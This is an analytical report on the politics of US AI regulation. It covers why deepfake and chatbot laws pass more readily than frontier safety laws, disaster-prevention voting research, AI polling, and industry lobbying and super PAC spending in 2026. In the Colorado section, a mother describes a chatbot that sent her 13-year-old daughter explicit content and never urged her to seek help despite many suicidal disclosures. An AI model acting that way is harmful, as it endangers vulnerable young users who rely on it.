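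Free riding is less of a problem for the developers because there are only five of them. They can see who is contributing, and one might find it worthwhile to pay for the whole campaign. Olson accepted that large groups sometimes organise. They often do so through bodies that people join for other reasons, such as professional services or insurance, which can then lobby too.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned a related argument by the economist George Stigler into a formula. A politician chooses the policy that gives the largest margin of support:

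*M* = *n* × *f* − (*N* − *n*) × *h*

Here *M* is the margin, *N* is the number of voters and *n* is the number who benefit. *f* is the chance that someone who benefits is supportive, and *h* is the chance that someone who loses is opposed. Both depend on how much each person gains or loses and whether they know about it.

In an invented state with a million voters, either of the senator's bills would benefit 990,000 people and impose costs on the other 10,000. If one beneficiary in a thousand votes for her because of the frontier bill, she gains 990 votes. If a fifth of those who bear its costs vote against her, she loses 2,000, so *M* is −1,010. For the deepfake bill, suppose publicised victims lead one beneficiary in a hundred to vote for her, and lower costs lead only one in twenty of those who bear them to vote against her. She gains 9,900 votes and loses 500, so *M* is 9,400. She therefore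 has an electoral reason to support only the deepfake bill, even though both bills benefit the same number of people.

In Peltzman's model, the winning side doesn't get everything it wants, because each increase in the burden on the losing side brings more opposition and the politician stops early. She can also reduce opposition by treating members of the same group differently. Peltzman was mainly writing about regulated prices, but his argument suggests that a legislature facing organised companies will often narrow a bill instead of rejecting it. The revenue threshold in the frontier laws, which spares smaller developers, is the kind of bargain he would expect.

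Wilson combined these ideas by asking whether a policy's costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. DeLong lists the four resulting kinds of politics, and the table below sorts AI policies into them.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits are spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics: making AI developers pay publishers for training data | Entrepreneurial politics: frontier safety laws, companion chatbot rules, the duty to remove intimate deepfakes |
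| **Costs are spread over many** | Client politics: tax breaks for data centres | Majoritarian politics: making it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes |

Client politics tends to be quiet because the beneficiaries lobby and the people who pay barely notice. State tax breaks for data centres lasted for years this way, until residents began to connect data centres with their power bills. In entrepreneurial politics, the companies that would pay are organised and the people who would benefit are not, so a bill usually needs a politician or campaigner to push for it. Mayhew's example is Senator Warren Magnuson, who nearly lost his seat in 1962 and then built a new reputation as a defender of consumers.

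The criminal ban on intimate deepfakes was easy to pass partly because the people who publish them are scattered and have no lobby. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to remove the images, which imposes concentrated costs on companies to protect anyone who might become a victim. Frontier safety laws likewise impose concentrated costs on developers to protect the public. Wilson's table puts the removal duty and frontier safety laws in the same cell, so it cannot explain why Congress passed only the removal duty.

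Algorithmic discrimination is also hard to classify. Colorado's 2024 law spread its costs across thousands of employers and software vendors, but businesses still lobbied heavily to change it. Costs spread that widely would suggest majoritarian politics and weak opposition. Many of the businesses already belonged to trade associations, as Olson would have expected.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter from a textbook on political analysis, keeps Wilson's four kinds of politics but defines them by whether each side is organised, because the spread of costs and benefits is partly a result of politics and cannot simply be treated as a cause. In the frontier laws, for example, legislators chose the revenue threshold that put the costs on so few firms. The chapter's example of a badly organised group is the future victims of gun violence, who do not yet know who they are. Future victims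 of an AI catastrophe do not know either, whereas Elliston Berry, Francesca Mani and Megan Garcia could all campaign.

On this version, a visible victim can move a bill from one kind of politics to another by giving the public side an organiser. Victims explain only part of the difference. Removing an image within 48 hours is also much cheaper than delaying a model that cost $100 million to train, so a platform has less reason to fight than a model developer does. The removal duty is also easier to write and check than a ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe nobody has seen. Frontier models also raise a question that the legal scholar Peter Schuck asked about Wilson's table and DeLong repeats: what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall?

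### What the record should show

These explanations overlap, but each implies something different about which bills should pass and when.

| Main cause | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Visible victims | When two rules cost companies about the same, the one with a named victim passes sooner, and its terms follow that victim's case. |
| Fear of blame | Bills with victims pass almost unanimously when there is a recorded vote. Those that fail usually do so without one. |
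| Scarce attention | Bills pass soon after an event if a draft was ready. They stall or lose force when the news moves on. |
| Concentrated costs | Companies weaken or stop expensive bills even when victims are well known. Cheap bills pass even when nobody has been hurt. |
| Ease of writing the rule | For the same victims, a duty that anyone can check passes sooner than a broad duty to prevent harm. |

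Intimate deepfakes and frontier catastrophe fit nearly every row, so comparing a strict chatbot law with a frontier law that requires only disclosure is more useful for telling the causes apart. The chatbot law should pass first if visible victims matter most, and the frontier law should pass first if the cost to companies matters most. This comparison is still imperfect, because a campaign by a victim's family may make companies accept a cost they would otherwise have fought.

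## Do voters reward relief and ignore prevention?

If Mayhew and Arnold are right about what voters notice, a president should gain votes by helping people after a disaster but few by preventing one. Researchers can test this with natural disasters, because governments spend measurable sums before and after them. The best-known study of American elections found this pattern. Later surveys suggest that voters do want prevention but seldom hear about it.

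### Votes for disaster relief

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every US county. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. For each election, they added up what each county had received over the previous three years.

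A county on the Gulf coast differs from one in Nebraska in many ways besides its disaster spending, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections and controlled for national shifts in the vote each year. They also controlled for disaster damage and for the county's previous vote, since counties that had backed the president's party tended to get more relief.

Relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. If the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person, the party could expect to gain about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief.

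Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals, but not relief spending on shared needs such as clearing debris. The same preference might explain why they did not reward preparedness spending, since a levee protects a whole town but doesn't pay individuals. The data cannot settle this, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would have rewarded such payments.

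Healy and Malhotra tested several other explanations. Voters gave no reward even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which counts against the idea that they credit the wrong president for slow projects. They rewarded larger projects, which should be easier to notice, no more than small ones. Nor did they respond only to spending just before the election. But the researchers had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had never heard of the work.

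Other research supports the finding on relief. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) cites three studies in which voters rewarded leaders for relief money, prompt disaster declarations or visible crisis management. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 looks like an exception. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Most news coverage was about the botched rescue effort, and the money came later.

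### Where the $15 estimate comes from

Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. They compared each county's disaster damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in preparedness spending reduced damage by about 0.105%.

Damage to property and crops averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle, so a 0.105% reduction would avoid about $49.4 million. The extra 1% of preparedness cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar spent avoided about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.

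A levee also protects people in later cycles, though it wears out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear. Over four years these reduce the value of the saving by a factor of (1.04 × 1.06)⁴, or about 1.48. They applied the reduction to the first cycle and again to each one after it:

$4.98 + $3.36 + $2.27 + … ≈ $15

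This figure is much less certain than people quoting it tend to suggest. The study's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27, even if the assumptions about interest and wear are right. The estimate is also an average, and governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less. But it leaves out deaths and injuries, so it may understate the savings. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15.

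Even by the low estimate of the return on preparedness, the government was spending too little on it relative to relief. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Nobody can calculate a similar return for frontier safety laws, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with past spending.

### Why a rational voter might punish prevention

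Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which fully rational voters behave in much the same way. These voters are certain that politicians spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish a politician who spent more.

This result follows from the model's assumption that politicians know their own motives but voters don't know them. A mayor may propose a seawall because the town needs one, or because a friend owns the construction company. Voters can't easily tell which before a storm, but afterward they can see that a ruined house needs rebuilding.

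To illustrate the inference, suppose each of 100 towns could build a seawall that would cost $10 million and prevent $20 million of damage, and everyone knows this. Eighty of the mayors are public-spirited and 20 are self-serving, but voters can't tell them apart. Self-serving mayors like construction contracts, so 12 of the 20 build the wall. Most public-spirited mayors are afraid of looking corrupt, so only eight of the 80 build it.

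| | Built the wall | Did not build it | All mayors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-spirited | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Self-serving | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Chance that a mayor is self-serving | 60% | 10% | 20% |

A voter whose mayor built the wall should conclude that he has a 60% chance of being self-serving, compared with 20% for a challenger she knows nothing about. The wall will stay up whoever wins, so she votes for the challenger. If her mayor built nothing, the chance that he is self-serving is only 10%, and she keeps him. Across the 100 towns, voters re-elect the 80 mayors who didn't build the wall, even though it was worth twice its cost.

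The pattern also reinforces itself. Public-spirited mayors who want another term learn not to build the wall, which gives voters even more reason to suspect that a mayor who builds it is self-serving. If only four public-spirited mayors built it, the chance that a builder was self-serving would rise to 75%.

Gailmard and Patty show that distrust could produce the election results, but the results would be the same if voters had never heard of the spending. An experiment in *Who Do You Trust?*, by Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline, offers some direct evidence of distrust. Groups of four players paid for an imaginary levee whose cost only a fifth player, the leader, knew. In one version, the leader could keep a quarter of any surplus. When leaders claimed the highest possible cost, 32% of players believed them if they could not profit from lying, and 20% did if they could. Distrust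 reduced the share of players who paid their full part, but only from 61% to 51%.

*To Act or not to Act?* (2020) presents another formal model, in which politicians face a different risk: voters may punish them for precautions that later look unnecessary and wasteful.

President Trump showed a similar suspicion about motives when AI developers called for regulation. A voter might also wonder whether a frontier safety bill would protect her or just burden the largest developers' rivals. The seawall example fits such bills only loosely, though, because they involve little public money and a corrupt politician has less to gain from them.

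### What voters say about prevention

Election results show what voters rewarded, which may differ from what they wanted. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly what they wanted, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after the Covid-19 pandemic had faded from the news. Neither sample was random, but the researchers weighted both to resemble the population.

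In a 2021 survey, 69% of respondents wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The survey included a warning that more spending might mean higher taxes. Respondents also read arguments for each side, and support for prevention still exceeded support for relief afterward.

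People often give pollsters the answer that sounds responsible. To check for this, the researchers asked what came to mind about disaster spending before mentioning prevention or relief. In response, 30% brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief, so the survey had not given them the idea of prevention.

They then asked about hypothetical governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending did. It raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

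This result is nearly the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found, but both can be right. Every respondent in the survey knew exactly what the governor had done. Real voters see relief efforts on the news after a hurricane, but few read about a flood control budget. Respondents also had little else to judge the governor by, so the survey probably overstates how much prevention would help a governor in a real campaign.

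Ballot measures are a better test of whether people mean what they say, because voters who approve one may have to pay for it. Gilens and colleagues found 12 state measures devoted to preparing for natural disasters between 1990 and 2022. Legislatures put 11 of these on general election ballots, and voters approved nine (82%). Voters approved about 75% of all the measures that legislatures put on general election ballots. With only 11 cases, the difference is about one measure, so voters seem to like prevention about as much as the other things legislatures ask them to approve.

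One of the 12 was California's $4.1 billion flood protection bond. It passed with 64% of the vote in 2006, the year after Katrina, and its supporters cited the hurricane in their ballot argument. Experts had warned about the state's levees before Katrina, but large-scale action came only afterwards.

Voters on a ballot measure decide only about the levee, but in an election for governor they have to weigh it against the candidate's party, record and positions on other issues. The ballot results are therefore good evidence that people support prevention, but they don't show that a politician would win votes by providing it.

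In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent who received no extra information gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino saw this as a sign of public reluctance to fund preparedness, because it was below half. Gilens and colleagues read the same number as strong support. Their reading seems more reasonable, since the federal government had been spending about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

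Some respondents first read that more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness about $5 million more than the others did. Having lived through a disaster did not consistently change how much respondents gave. If that holds for AI, people who have been harmed by a chatbot or a deepfake may not support prevention more than anyone else does.

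### Legislators who misread their voters

Politicians may neglect prevention partly because they misjudge what voters want. In *Legislators Do Not Harness Voter Support for Disaster Preparedness* (2022), summarised by Gilens and colleagues, Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor found that state legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness. Legislators also gave more weight to constituents' support for relief. When the researchers told members of the public what their state was spending, people on average wanted about six times as much for both relief and preparedness.

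A legislator who wrongly assumes that voters don't care about prevention has little reason to publicise it, so voters don't hear about it and can't reward it. The lack of reward then seems to confirm the assumption. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), survey co-author Nicholas Short says officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more in prevention.

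That advice assumes that officials can get voters to notice prevention. Project Impact, a federal programme in the late 1990s, may have done so. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in counties with the programme than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

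Interest in prevention can also fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked flood and hurricane protection first. The questions differed, but the drop is too large for the wording alone to explain.

### Impatience or doubt?

People might value a future benefit less than an immediate one because they would rather have something now, or because they doubt the future benefit will arrive. If a government promises someone $100 of benefits in 20 years, and she thinks there is a 40% chance it will deliver, she should value the promise at $40 even if she is perfectly patient.

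In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews traced people's discounting of future benefits mainly to uncertainty rather than impatience. In later work they found that support for a long-term policy also depended on whether people trusted the body that would carry it out.

Impatience still plays some part. In Bechtel and Mannino's survey, the most patient respondents allocated about $2 million more of the $100 million to preparedness than the least patient did, and were more willing to support a local flood dam. But the information about Katrina had more than twice the effect on how people divided the money, which is closer to what Jacobs and Matthews would expect.

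A frontier safety law raises both kinds of doubt, because a voter may be unsure that a catastrophe is coming and unsure that a company's published framework would stop it. She could oppose the law for either reason and still care a great deal about the future.

### Sympathy for a named victim

People tend to give more help to one specific person than to many anonymous ones, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. In one experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007, *Sympathy and Callousness*) asked people to donate to a hunger charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave more than twice as much as those who read statistics about millions of hungry people.

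Later research found a much weaker effect. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 studies in *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016) and found an average correlation of 0.05, which means that identifying the victim explained about 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. The effect was clearest for a single poor child shown in a photograph. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023) and found no effect.

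These experiments measured what people did after reading a short description of a stranger. Elliston Berry and Megan Garcia campaigned for many months, so the experiments do not rule out their influence on Congress or the states. But the weak results make it harder to explain deepfake and chatbot laws by voters' sympathy alone. A named victim may matter more through her effect on reporters and legislators.

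### Polls on AI

Most Americans say they want AI regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, published in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% were more worried that it would go too far. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. Few respondents would notice slower development in their own lives, so it was easy to agree to.

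Pew also found that two thirds of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information, 56% about job losses and 55% about biased decisions. Public indifference to algorithmic discrimination therefore does not explain why Colorado and other states retreated from laws against it.

There is much less evidence that AI decides votes. Before the 2024 presidential election, Pew asked registered voters how important each of ten issues would be to their choice. The economy came first, with 81% calling it very important, and AI was not on the list. Pew chose the issues, so the omission is weak evidence of what voters cared about. But Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and very few named AI in 2025.

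A voter can tell a pollster in a moment that she supports a rule, but to vote on it she has to know where the candidates stand, see a difference between them, and care enough to reject the one she would otherwise choose. A Republican who wants frontier models tested will usually still vote for a Republican who opposes testing. Broad agreement can even make an issue matter less in an election. If both candidates promise to protect children from chatbots, a voter who cares only about that issue has no reason to prefer either one.

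All of these polls came before the alarm of September 2026, and AI may matter more to voters now. House Republican leaders, who put off the main AI safety bills, may have misjudged their voters, as state legislators did on disaster preparedness. The November results alone cannot show whether they did, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections.

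## How does industry lobbying change which harms are regulated?

AI companies and their investors spent record amounts on lobbying and elections in 2026. They lost most of the close races they entered that November, so the election is poor evidence that money decides AI policy. Their influence is easier to trace in particular bills. Companies have fought broad legal duties, accepted or helped write narrow ones, and tried to move decisions from the states to the federal government.

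### Lobbying in Washington and the states

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the news division of the watchdog group POGO. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

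Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI labs. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

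These totals overstate what companies spent on AI rules, because federal reports do not divide a company's spending by subject. Meta also lobbies on social media, and Nvidia on chip exports. The totals leave out state lobbying, such as the 2025 fight over Colorado's AI Act, because each state keeps its own records.

Companies also put money into state elections. In California, Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups active in legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026). Anastasakos (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* that Meta had assembled $65 million for the midterms but took back $25 million before election day.

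### Campaign money in 2026

In federal elections, most of the industry's money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they act independently of candidates. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats. About $50 million of it helped Democrats.

Two rival networks accounted for most of that money. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and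 has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network on condition that it not use the money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

The super PAC networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future therefore helped defeat a sponsor of a frontier safety law without electing an opponent of such laws.

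The table combines Sataua's figures with those in White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending by groups that want light rules | Spending by groups that want stronger rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | | Graham lost |
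| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost in November |
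| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Republicans lost six of the seven November races in the table, whichever side the AI money was on. The party's bad year probably explains more of these results than AI policy does.

Leading the Future avoided most close races in the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where money could reward an ally but not change the result. It finished with just over $20 million unspent. Backing safe candidates also makes a group's record look better. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors copied. Fairshake claimed to have backed the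 winner in 86 of 93 races, but its candidates won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The money itself became an issue in some campaigns. Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline", and an advertisement in North Carolina attacked Buckhout for her super PAC support. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against those companies and has an interest in calling the message a success. The advertisements most often linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night.

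In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio supports his claim, though a group that favours tougher rules funded it. About three quarters of respondents said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

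### Spending is not the same as influence

A company has influenced a law if the law would have been different without its efforts, and spending totals cannot show that. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and leading individuals before the midterms, and argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. But companies also spend more when they expect to lose, so heavy spending can be a sign of weakness.

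*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, is the best-known test of whether money decides lobbying outcomes. It followed 98 issues in Washington over several years and found that the side with more resources did not win much more often, but the side defending existing policy usually won. Congress has passed no frontier safety law, so this pattern favours AI developers there, who only need to prevent one. It works against them in California and New York, which now have such laws.

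Super PACs may also influence legislators they spend nothing on. If a legislator drops a bill for fear of ending up like Bores, campaign records won't show it. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage comes from this kind of fear. Illinois was a small test of this for AI, and the threat did not deter legislators there. The state's House passed its frontier bill unanimously in May 2026, while Leading the Future was campaigning against Bores.

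Research on how AI companies influence policy relies mostly on interviews. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve an industry at the public's expense. Agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems policymakers think about, came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9.

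Those numbers are weaker evidence than a measured effect on laws, because they only show how often experts named each method. Still, agenda-setting is directly relevant to which harms legislatures choose to regulate. Industry could influence the agenda of New Jersey's AI committee without making any campaign donations, because the committee drew heavily on industry for advice.

### Blocking a broad bill: SB 1047

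California's SB 1047 would have kept unreasonably dangerous frontier models off the market, and the campaign against it was correspondingly large. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm run by two of Leading the Future's main donors, opposed it in 2024. That August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter to Senator Scott Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should deal with the most serious risks.

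Some investors and startup founders warned that California's SB 1047 could send developers to prison for failing to foresee how people would misuse a model. The bill's perjury provision concerned false statements to the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, replied that an honest mistake is not perjury, but he still dropped the provision.

In July, Anthropic asked Wiener to remove the planned regulatory division from his bill and to limit the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. He made many of the changes it wanted. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

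Opponents had more success with politicians outside the legislature. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". But Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill.

The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins despite the campaign against it, so opponents had only the governor left to persuade. His veto message is mixed evidence that they persuaded him. He opened with the number of leading AI companies in California, which suggests he took seriously the warnings that companies would leave. But he rejected an argument close to OpenAI's position, that the state had no role in regulating AI's risks to national security.

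SB 53 offers more direct evidence that lobbying affects a law's content, because legislators dropped its outside audits and cut its penalties after opponents raised concerns. Even when companies could not stop a frontier AI law, they could make compliance much cheaper.

### Writing a narrow bill: Colorado's HB26-1263

A company that opposes a chatbot bill outright may have to argue with a bereaved parent in front of a committee, so supporting a weaker bill is safer. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* quotes parents and advocates who say this happened with HB26-1263, which they describe as the work of Google's lobbyists. The bill passed its final Senate reading in May 2026 by 24 votes to 11 and went to Governor Polis.

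Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide after using a chatbot, called for a veto of the bill. She said the chatbot had sent Juliana sexually explicit content and had never urged her to talk to a trusted adult, even though Juliana told it about suicidal thoughts more than 50 times. Montoya objected that the bill would leave children with whatever protection a company decided was "technically feasible".

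Suppose a law requires companies to take only feasible measures, and a company's filter catches 70% of messages about suicide while a slower, more expensive one would catch 95%. The company can argue that the better filter would make its product unusable. The state would then have to prove otherwise, mostly with information the company holds.

Some limit of this kind is defensible, because no developer can guarantee what a chatbot will say in every conversation, and an absolute duty might lead companies to shut minors out altogether. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing the LEAD for Kids Act.

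The account of Google's role comes from the bill's critics. Even if Google's lobbyists wrote the whole bill, Colorado might have passed no chatbot bill in 2026 without them. Lobbyists often supply drafts. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, describes much lobbying as free labour and expertise for legislators who already share the lobbyist's aims. A part-time legislator with few staff has good reason to accept such help, especially when news of a child's death has created demand for quick action and the company has a draft ready.

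Industry drafting can lead legislatures to pass more laws on visible harms but make those laws weaker. Someone counting state laws would see HB26-1263 as a prompt response to children hurt by chatbots, although the mother of one of those children wanted the governor to reject it.

Companies can also keep opposing a law after it passes. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued almost immediately over a Minnesota law that requires mental health warnings on social media, arguing that it violates the First Amendment.

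### Moving the decision to Washington: preemption

Fighting bills in fifty states is expensive, and a company that loses in California may have to change its product everywhere. A federal law that overrides state laws would solve both problems. If Congress blocks state laws without setting its own standard, companies do not have to accept a federal rule in exchange.

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws into a large budget bill, which the House passed by one vote. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions had to concern federal money, so Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition of receiving broadband funds. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to support a ban on state AI regulation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic,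 opposed the moratorium in The New York Times, calling ten years "far too blunt an instrument".

The moratorium threatened laws on visible harms as well as laws on catastrophic risk, so it united people who rarely work together. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, and Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version that would have spared some laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

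Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill late that year but left it out. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump used threats. The order created a task force to sue states over AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", and it told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also told his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress.

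The exceptions for child safety and data centre infrastructure appear in the instructions for that draft law. They do not formally stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, but Brennen argues that they signalled which laws were less likely to become targets. They also made political sense as a concession to the child safety campaigners who had helped defeat the moratorium. There was no similar exception for frontier safety or anti-discrimination laws.

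States then passed many laws in both exempt areas. Brennen thinks both areas would have attracted attention anyway, and legislators in Colorado were already trying to weaken their discrimination law before Trump signed the order. If the threat to broadband money had deterred states, those with the most to lose should have passed fewer AI laws. Whether the data fit that prediction depends on how California is counted. By July 2026, the states with a new AI law stood to receive $742 million on average and the others $921 million, which is consistent with deterrence. Counting California among the states with a new law, as has been the case since September, reverses the result, with averages of $874 million and $780 million.

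In March 2026, the White House followed the order with guidelines for Congress that supported protections for children and controls on power prices driven up by data centres, according to *US States Move Forward With AI Laws*. Members of Congress have since disagreed about how much state law to preempt. The FRONTIER Act would suspend state laws on AI development, while the House's package on children's online safety would let states keep stricter rules. Neither became law before the November election.

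Brennen notes that the administration has restricted or delayed the release of some of the newest frontier models on national security grounds, while opposing states' attempts to regulate them. Companies therefore still face federal intervention, but through decisions that a president can make or reverse without a vote.

### Divisions within the industry, and Anthropic's draft bill

The network that wanted stronger rules outspent its rival on Bores by almost two to one. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." AI companies also disagree about which laws they can accept. Anthropic supported SB 53 and opposed the 2025 moratorium, while Leading the Future's donors have paid for a campaign to replace state laws with a lighter national standard.

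A company that asks for regulation may still be acting in its own interest. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The theory is that a large developer welcomes expensive rules because smaller competitors cannot afford them. The state frontier laws fit this theory badly, because their revenue threshold spares smaller competitors. A better reason for suspicion is that these laws mostly require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which Anthropic was already doing.

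Safety advocates, who usually agree with Anthropic, criticised its proposal for a federal AI law. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require model evaluators to be licensed, and the government could stop a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

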